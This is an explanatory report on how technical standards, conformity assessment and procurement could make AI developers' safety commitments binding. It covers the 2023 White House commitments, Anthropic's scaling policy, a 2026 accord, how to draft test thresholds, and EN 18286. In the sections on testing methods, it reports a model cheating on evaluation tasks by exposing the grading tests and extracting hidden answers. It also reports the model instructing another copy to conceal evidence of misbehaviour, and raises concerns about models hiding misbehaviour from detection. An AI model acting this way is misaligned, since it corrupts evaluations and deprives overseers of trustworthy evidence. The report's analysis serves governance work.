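# How technical standards and procurement rules could make AI safety commitments binding

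## What makes a safety commitment binding

A safety commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. Large developers have made many such promises since 2023. Some were promises to governments, made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others are company policies on what the developer will do when a model becomes capable of serious harm. Usually, the company alone has decided whether it kept its promises.

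One proposed way to make safety commitments binding, borrowed from older industries, is for experts to turn them into technical standards that governments then require, either by law or as a condition of buying the product. Supporters favor this approach partly because it does not have to wait for a treaty such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Whether it works depends on what "binding" means, and people use the word loosely.

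### Four tests

A commitment binds when someone other than the promiser can establish a breach and impose a consequence. That takes four things:

1. a checkable duty: the wording is precise enough that two competent outsiders with the same evidence would normally agree on whether the company has met it;
2. someone entitled to check: a person or office with a right to see the evidence, which the company cannot refuse or withdraw;
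3. a consequence for breach: a fine, a lost contract, a ban on sale or some other cost that an outsider can impose;
4. no right of the promiser to change the duty alone.

It is easy to overlook who can change a commitment. Even a precise duty with an auditor and a penalty does not bind a company that can reword it a week before the audit.

A duty to publish a one-page statement every January could pass all four tests without making anyone safer. Failing the tests does not show bad faith either, since a company may keep an unenforceable promise for years out of conviction or concern for its reputation. But outsiders have no way to hold the company to that promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

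### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models (having testers try to make them misbehave), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

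In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. The commitments gave no criteria for deciding this, so the researchers wrote their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a verbatim excerpt, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

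The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight areas, at either 17% (the paper's abstract) or 22.9% (its results). The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34.4%, and red-teaming, the first item on the companies' list, averaged only about 35%. Watermarking and other marking of AI-made content averaged 92%, but many companies earned those points without doing anything, because they make no audio or image models.

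These numbers measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Apart from a commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, so a low score does not show that a company broke its commitments. But more than a year after most of the companies signed, an attentive outsider often could not tell whether they had kept them.

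The scorers' initial disagreement suggests that these commitments are hard to check. The two scorers first agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call that substantial agreement, but roughly half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers disagreed even though the researchers had already split the text into small pieces. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, it is unclear what would count as meeting a promise to "protect children". They gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

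The scope of the July 2023 text was also uncertain. It covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and "current" could mean either July 2023 or the date of each later release. For the September signatories, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model.

Nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Salesforce judged that it had met the promise on outside reporting because it paid people who found bugs. Wang and colleagues disagreed because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems, and no one had the authority to settle the matter. Companies could also drop a commitment without anyone's permission.

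### Anthropic's change of policy

A company can make far more detailed safety commitments in its own policies than it will sign at the White House. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

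Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Its new safety roadmap contains goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic still promises to delay, but in narrower circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors at that capability level have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

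Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This collective-action problem is a serious concern, and it is hard to see how a single company's promise could solve it. It is also an argument for rules that bind every developer. Anthropic agrees, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments in the shorter term.

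Parts of Anthropic's policy are easy to check. Anthropic undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it has. The duty to delay is harder to check because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a company did not believe what it claimed to.

Anthropic largely sets the terms of outside review. Version 3.0 of its policy required an external review of a risk report only if the report covered highly capable models and had significant redactions, and people within Anthropic's governance judged whether a report met those conditions. Reviewers may publish criticism, but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. A third party also reviews compliance with procedure, but not outcomes, about once a year. The policy sets no outside penalty for a breach.

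Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* fails the test of unilateral change because the company can amend it alone. Its board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions, 3.0 to 3.4. Some changes tightened the policy. For example, Anthropic (2026) records in its log that version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. Other changes loosened it. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted text to the rest.

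An older episode shows the problem on a small scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. Its revised policy clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months, on the ground that rushed evaluations are worse. The lapse was trivial, the disclosure was candid, and the reason may well be right, but Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed.

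Some of this content has since become law. GovAI describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signing was voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

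The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. They will monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

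The external auditor is an advance on 2023. But the Accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore engage its own auditor, which will report to that company's board. The signatories will also meet to set the standards for their own work. Until they set them, an auditor will have little basis for deciding whether controls are "robust".

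On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in that month's announcements that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord.

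In December the task force and the signatories agreed on dates, which Reuters reported on 4 December in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that second date. The dates make part of the Accord checkable, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of 2026. The story mentions no penalty for missing them.

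Outside the Accord, the US Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the Force, can take legal action against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim about safety might qualify. Such a case would depend on whether the claim misled people, not on whether the safeguard was good enough. The Accord's text leaves room for a firmer approach, allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

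### Standards, conformity assessment and procurement

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for repeated use. A standard for kettles might set how hot the handle may get and how a laboratory should measure its temperature. Standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE, and in Europe CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

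A specification is a requirement worded so that an outsider can check whether a company has met it, and not every sentence in a standard is one. Some standards also cover the organisation rather than its product. A management-system standard prescribes how a company runs its processes, such as by requiring it to assess risks and assign someone to deal with them. A developer could follow such a standard faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

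Conformity assessment means checking that a product or an organisation meets a specification. The company may do this itself and declare the result, an independent auditor may do it, or a government may run its own tests. Self-declaration is cheap and quick, but the company is still assessing its own compliance, as in 2023.

Procurement is purchasing by public authorities, under legal rules on how they choose suppliers and what their contracts say. It can make a safety commitment binding because the buyer can enforce the contract. A ministry that writes a safety requirement into a contract can withhold payment or cancel if the seller does not comply, provided the contract gives it those rights. The US General Services Administration has used this approach in a contract clause for large language models, effective 19 October 2026.

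### The chain from promise to sanction

Eight steps lead from a developer's promise to an enforceable and lasting duty. The example in the table starts with a real phrase from the 2023 commitments, "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The later steps in the example are invented.

| Link | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A developer announces what it will do | Only staff who need the weights will have access to them |
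| Specification | Drafters reword the promise so that an outsider can check it | The developer lists the authorised roles, logs every access and removes access within a day when someone changes jobs |
| Adoption | A standards body agrees on the text and publishes it | The rule becomes a clause in a standard on model security |
| Legal reference | A law or regulation points to the standard | Developers above a certain size have to meet the clause |
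| Contract term | A public buyer writes the requirement into its purchases | The supplier has to meet it, and so do its subcontractors |
| Check | Someone with a right of access compares conduct with the text | An auditor draws a sample from the log and compares it with staff records |
| Sanction | A regulator or buyer imposes a consequence | The regulator fines the developer, or the buyer cancels |
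| Revision | A body that the developer does not control updates the text | A new edition covers AI agents that have access to the weights as well as staff |

A promise remains voluntary if any element needed to make it binding is missing. The 2023 commitments lacked a specification, so researchers had to write one before they could score anyone. The Accord's signatories have promised to set standards and hire auditors, but no law or contract obliges them to.

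Statutes and procurement contracts can partly substitute for each other. A contract can require a supplier to meet a standard that no statute mentions, and a statute can bind a developer that never sells to the state. If only one is in place, a safety commitment remains voluntary for any developer or model that the statute or contract does not cover.

A safety commitment gradually stops being binding if its text isn't revised as models change. The old requirements stay enforceable, but developers can decide for themselves whether to adopt the new safeguards that newer models need.

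## Turning a safety principle into a requirement that can be checked

The first step in turning a promise into a specification is to choose what to regulate. A requirement can apply to how the developer works, how the model performs, or how testers measure the model. The kettle standard could cover all three if it also required the manufacturer to inspect every batch.

### Process, performance and test method

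A process requirement binds the organisation. It might require a developer to assess the risks of each model and have a named officer sign the assessment. An auditor can check this from documents and interviews without running the model. But the developer can still decide how much risk is acceptable.

A performance requirement specifies the result a developer must achieve. For example, a model might have to refuse at least 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. The developer can choose how to meet the requirement, whether through training, filters or limits on who may use the model. This kind of requirement is closer to what the public cares about, but it means little until someone decides which requests to test the model with and what counts as a refusal.

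A test-method requirement settles those questions by fixing the requests, the number of attempts and the rules for grading answers, which whoever runs the test must follow. On its own, it doesn't set a required score, so a developer could run the test properly, get an alarming result and still release the model.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A developer can ignore every "should" in such a standard and still comply with it. A quick way to judge a draft is to search for "shall" and see what follows.

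### What the existing texts require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management-system standard for AI. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide what to do about those risks. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any of them if it justifies the omission. An independent auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

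Almost all of this concerns process. One control requires the organisation to define how it tests its systems and by what criteria, but lets it choose both. Two certified companies could therefore examine identical models and reach opposite decisions about release. An auditor can find a breach if a company skipped its internal audit, but not merely because its model can help someone attack a power grid. EN 18286, a European quality-management standard for AI, also mainly concerns process.

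The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance without a certification scheme. It groups its advice under four functions: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities; "map" covers the system's context and likely harms; "measure" covers testing and monitoring; and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks, including whether to go ahead at all. The framework covers measurement in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001. It recommends, for example, that organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and write down which risks they cannot measure. But NIST deliberately let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

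A law or contract that only requires a company to "follow the NIST framework" would give an inspector little to check. The drafter would have to choose particular outcomes from the framework, replace "should" with "shall", and specify what evidence would prove each one was achieved.

The European Union has done some of that work for one process requirement. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary text that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. Measure 8.1 of that chapter requires developers to allocate four responsibilities. Roughly, risk oversight means supervising how the company handles risk, risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, risk support and monitoring means helping and watching the people who manage them,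 and risk assurance means having someone independent of those people confirm that the arrangements work.

These words leave much open to argument, such as whether the head of product could both own a risk and provide assurance about it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the European Commission's digital directorate published on 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The paper first interprets the text as a lawyer would, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Finally, it turns the results into priorities for developers and a detailed checklist.

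Researchers who grade companies' safety policies have had to write similar lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) breaks risk governance into criteria such as an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI, and a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. An outsider can check most of these against an organisation chart, a budget and meeting minutes. A risk officer with no staff can do little, so Measure 8.2 of the code requires developers to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

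### A worked example: testing before release

A safety promise can sound specific and still require very little. If a developer promises to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, it could keep that promise by asking its model three questions on the morning of the launch.

The drafter first has to choose which capability to test, since no single test covers them all. Suppose the capability is breaking into computer networks without human help, and a standards body has published a test suite of 50 simulated networks. The wordings below are invented, and real drafters would need evidence for the numbers.

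| Element | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Our most capable models | The developer shall submit the exact version it plans to release, with every tool that any customer will have, and a copy with the safeguards switched off |
| Trigger | Before release | The test shall take place before customers, or staff outside the team that built the model, can use it, and again after further training or the addition of a tool |
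| Method | Rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations | The tester shall run edition 1 of the suite, with ten attempts of up to eight hours per network, at the highest reasoning setting and with the most effective software set-up that any customer will have |
| Threshold | Significant cyber capabilities | The model crosses the threshold if the copy without safeguards breaks into five or more of the 50 networks, each at least once in ten attempts |
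| Tester | Independent experts, where appropriate | The tester shall be a laboratory that the regulator has approved, that has no financial interest in the result, and that may publish its conclusions without the developer's consent |
| Record | We will document our findings | The laboratory shall keep all settings, transcripts and scores for five years, and shall send the regulator a report in the standard's format within ten days |
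| Action on failure | Appropriate mitigations | The developer shall not release the model or widen its internal use until it has added safeguards and the laboratory, after trying to get round them, finds that the model breaks into fewer than five networks |

**Object.** A safeguard can hide what a model is able to do, and users sometimes find ways around safeguards, so the laboratory needs a copy without them. This is feasible, since OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that METR calls "railfree" for testing. The strong wording covers "any customer" because developers sometimes give selected customers more than the public gets, through trusted-access programmes. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public version and have covered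 these programmes less consistently.

If a safety check is triggered only "before release", it misses what the model does inside the company. While monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found incidents that it shared with METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The European code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests during the model's life. The developer chooses when to run the lighter tests, based on time, training compute, user access or other measures, and must justify its choice.

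Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that a full test after every small update would be expensive. They propose that standards distinguish between what a developer can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and what requires a formal reassessment. In the cyber example, the drafter could let the laboratory run the test on ten networks after a minor update, and require all 50 if the result had changed by more than a stated amount.

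The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a single attempt proves little. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as how stable the measured properties remain when conditions are varied in a controlled way. Laboratories would take a baseline with fixed settings, then vary the conditions and report how much the results changed. They could also exchange ready-made test environments so that one laboratory could rerun another's tests. Some of the 50 networks should stay secret, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to fail on exactly those.

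The threshold of five in the table is a judgment about how much danger is tolerable, which no test can supply. Testers can measure how often a model succeeds, and security experts can estimate what that would mean for a real hospital or bank, but someone with the authority to set the threshold still has to choose it.

**Tester.** METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The strong wording removes that right, though a laboratory could still withhold trade secrets.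 Drafters also have to specify who is competent to do the work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on this question.

According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must submit a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards before release. The report's format matters. GovAI reports that biology evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) calls for each element to be specified clearly enough that an evaluator in one country can produce results a regulator in another can interpret. That would also save developers from preparing a different file for each government.

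**Action on failure.** If a developer judges a model's risks unacceptable, the code requires the developer to add safeguards and reassess the model. The strong wording requires the same steps, but the standard sets the criterion for acceptable risk and the laboratory applies it, whereas the code leaves both tasks to the developer.

Drafters can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which offers model text written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the European code, but also on California's SB-53. Because the text is written as a company policy, a drafter would have to rewrite it as duties owed to someone else.

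A draft is also worth testing before anyone adopts it. Two people can apply it separately to the same evidence, and the drafter can then rewrite the parts they disagree about. Even yes-or-no questions need this test, as Wang and colleagues found with the White House commitments.

### Why a threshold needs a fixed method

The threshold looks like the most objective part of the table, but testers can move a score a long way by changing the conditions.

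METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a set success rate, in this case 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's usual software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

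METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, it got 71 hours. When it counted them as successes, it got more than 270 hours, which is over 20 times the standard figure and well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule and covered under either of the others. The usual rule's estimate of 11.3 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a law that used the upper end of the interval would cover the model even under that rule. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

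It isn't obvious how a safety standard should score a model that cheats on a test. Marking cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether the model can do the task honestly. But a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task, and in a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. One option is for the laboratory to fix the bug the model exploited, repeat the attempt, and count it as a success if the model cheats again. That would overstate some models' abilities, but a regulator may prefer this to understating them.

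ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, isn't a safety test, but it shows the same problem with a different part of the method. In September 2026 its operator, ARC Prize, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same group of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions.

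The difference was mostly in memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories instead of losing them.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. With a pass threshold anywhere between 63% and 96%, Astra would have failed on the Standard harness and passed on the Provider Adapter, whatever its reasoning setting.

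OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company let the model keep its reasoning and compress its history. Comparisons that ignore such settings can mislead many people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard harness.

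Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model does with the tools its developer built for it, and it now reports both scores. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant to a safety threshold, because people will use the model with those tools. A safety threshold also changes a developer's incentives. OpenAI has good reason to prefer whichever harness gives its model the higher score on a puzzle benchmark, but a developer would have reason to prefer the lower score if a high one meant a delayed release.

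Even tests in the developer's own harness may not reveal the limit of a model's capability. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that lets the model execute code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game. Customers can build similar harnesses, so a careful drafter would set the threshold somewhat below the level of capability that is dangerous.

A threshold can be checked only if the method of measurement is fixed. The clause that sets the threshold should also specify the edition of the test, the harness, the reasoning setting, the computing budget, how to score cheating, and which end of the confidence interval counts. It also needs a rule for results that the test cannot measure, such as METR's 270 hours. The cautious rule is to treat such results as over the threshold.

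Specifying the test method makes results repeatable, but they may still be wrong. Two laboratories could get the same result for how many simulated networks a model can enter, even if the simulations are a poor guide to real networks.

### Process requirements and the paperwork objection

These difficulties are the main argument for process requirements. Standards usually rest on stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai doubt that AI testing has such methods yet. Models can often score well on benchmarks by relying on surface patterns, and a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. The tolerable error rate also depends on the use, and a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis.

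They therefore want general AI standards to cover processes, families of tests and the structure of evidence, and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest that standards require staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access while watching for early signs of harm.

Some facts about safety don't show up in any test of the finished model. METR considered none of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's practices also gave it some reassurance. The company had monitored internal use extensively, reported incidents, and refrained from training against the model's written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

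METR also warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. In its view, a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A model that hid its misbehaviour would meet a performance requirement just as well as one that behaved well. A process requirement could at least forbid the training practices most likely to produce concealment, and give inspectors the right to look for them.

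Critics have a point when they object that process requirements certify paperwork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes a criterion on whether a company has a strong risk culture. A company can meet it with components such as risk training and safety drills, or with a commitment to build such a culture. This is reasonable for grading a policy document, but in a binding standard it would let a company comply just by putting that commitment in writing.

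Deadlines and documents are often the easiest parts of a process to check. The European code requires developers to give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep a log of changes and review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. An inspector could verify all of this in an afternoon, but would need far longer to establish whether the framework is "state-of-the-art" or a safeguard "appropriate", and the developer could dispute both judgments.

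Better drafting can answer part of the objection, because a process requirement has more force when it covers decisions and powers. It might require that no model ship without the risk officer's signature, that the chief executive be unable to overrule a refusal, and that the auditor pick three past releases and trace what happened to each warning. The resulting records are harder to fake than a policy document. Even so, if the officer has signed every time, an auditor may struggle to tell whether the developer is safe or the officer was afraid to refuse.

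Drafters who can't yet justify a threshold can still specify the test method and require every developer to run the test and report the result. This would prevent developers from choosing a favorable test harness or scoring rule after seeing the scores, though it wouldn't block a release by itself. After a few dozen reports, a standards body would have some evidence about where to set a threshold, which it would largely have to guess now.

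## Getting a specification through a standards body

Even a requirement as precise as the strong wordings for the cyber test remains a private document until a standards committee approves it. The committee's members have their own employers and priorities, and they can propose changes to every number in the text. The committee's procedure determines who its members are, when outsiders first see the text, and how much opposition it takes to remove a clause.

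### From proposal to publication

Most standards bodies follow a similar sequence of proposal, working draft, public enquiry, vote and publication. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries, are a useful example because their standards can carry legal weight. Since June 2021 they have run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

A national body can propose a standard, and the European Commission can formally request one when an EU law needs technical detail. The proposal gives the standard a title and a scope. The scope is worth arguing about because members can later reject a clause that falls outside it. If the scope is "processes for testing AI systems", the drafter will have trouble adding a maximum score.

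A working group of experts appointed by national bodies then writes the draft. Someone who wants to take part usually applies to the body in their own country, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Experts comment on particular clauses, normally with replacement wording, and the group works through the comments in meetings. The drafting stage is the best time to insert a threshold or a test method, because the text is still changing and few people have committed themselves to it.

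During the public enquiry, which usually lasts about twelve weeks, each national body collects comments on the draft from interested parties in its country. The working group considers the comments and revises the text. The national bodies then vote on the final version, and the votes of larger countries count for more. Consumer groups, trade unions and Commission officials can attend committee meetings but cannot vote.

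If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard, and each national body must adopt it unchanged. The Commission also assesses any harmonised standard, meaning one written at its request to support an EU law, and if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

Standards committees work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from any significant interest on an important point. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so one company can't veto a standard. But a threshold that might delay a product gives several companies a reason to keep objecting, and the easiest compromise is often to replace a number with "appropriate" or a "shall" with a "should".

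A drafter should therefore decide in advance what to concede. In the cyber example, the committee could raise the threshold from five networks to eight and the clause would still be checkable. If it replaced the number with "a significant share of networks", two laboratories might reach different verdicts.

### Choosing a venue

CEN and CENELEC are slow. The average European standard takes around six years, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that aims to cut this to four. Other venues are faster, but their texts usually have less legal force. The durations in the table are rough, since a contested text can take much longer than a simple one.

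| Venue | Who takes part | Usual duration | Standing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies from around the world, which appoint experts | About three years | Voluntary, with international recognition; national and European bodies can adopt it |
| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies from 34 European countries, which appoint experts | About six years on average | A national standard in every member country; can support EU law if the Commission cites it |
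| ETSI | Companies, public authorities and universities, which join directly | Often a year or two for a technical specification, longer for a full European standard | Voluntary; its European standards can also support EU law |
| IEEE | Individual experts or, in some projects, organisations | Two to four years | Voluntary, with international recognition |
| NIST | US government staff, who consult the public | One to two years for a major framework | Guidance, unless a law, order or contract requires it |
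| Industry consortia | Member companies, and sometimes nonprofits | Often under a year | Binds only those who accept it by contract or membership, unless a law requires it |

The faster standards bodies can publish a specification within months when someone gives them a nearly finished text. The British government published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a consortium that writes specifications for recording where images and videos come from, formed in February 2021 and published its first specification in January 2022.

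NIST doesn't need a consensus among outside members. Its staff finished the AI Risk Management Framework about 18 months after first requesting public comments. But the government can change the agency's priorities, so a requirement that a later administration may dislike is less secure at NIST.

A drafter can take a specification to more than one organization in turn. A consortium or ETSI could publish the test method within a year, laboratories could try it, and a slower body could then adopt the tested version. This leaves the slower body's committee less to write, but it doesn't guarantee that a regulator will accept the result, as the history of Europe's first AI Act standard shows.

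### EN 18286: from request to citation

In May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the Act (request M/593). The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

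Article 17 of the Act requires providers of such systems to have a quality management system, a set of policies and procedures for keeping their products up to the required level. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses in light of its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense without accounting for harm to the people its product rejects for jobs.

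JTC 21 had to write its own standard and missed the original deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts. The Commission found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the work.

The quality management draft went out to the national bodies that same month, on 30 October according to Longterm Wiki. Voting closed on 11 June 2026, according to the entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) on iTeh, an online standards store. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. Most likely, the June date refers to the vote and the July date to a later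 formal step. BSI, Britain's national standards body, announced publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

The Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the decision was published in the Official Journal. Some sources give 19 October, but Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that this is when the Commission announced the citation, so compliance teams should use 14 October.

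The process took almost 41 months: about 29 before the public enquiry began, a little over seven for the enquiry and vote, and about four from the close of the vote to citation. Drafting is therefore the first place to look for ways to speed up a standard. A text that met the Commission's needs at the start might have saved a year or more, while a shorter vote would have saved weeks.

### What EN 18286 requires

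The October 2025 draft, which the committee could still change after the enquiry, treats "quality" as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. This is narrower than the everyday meaning and more useful to a regulator, because a product can satisfy its customers and still break the law.

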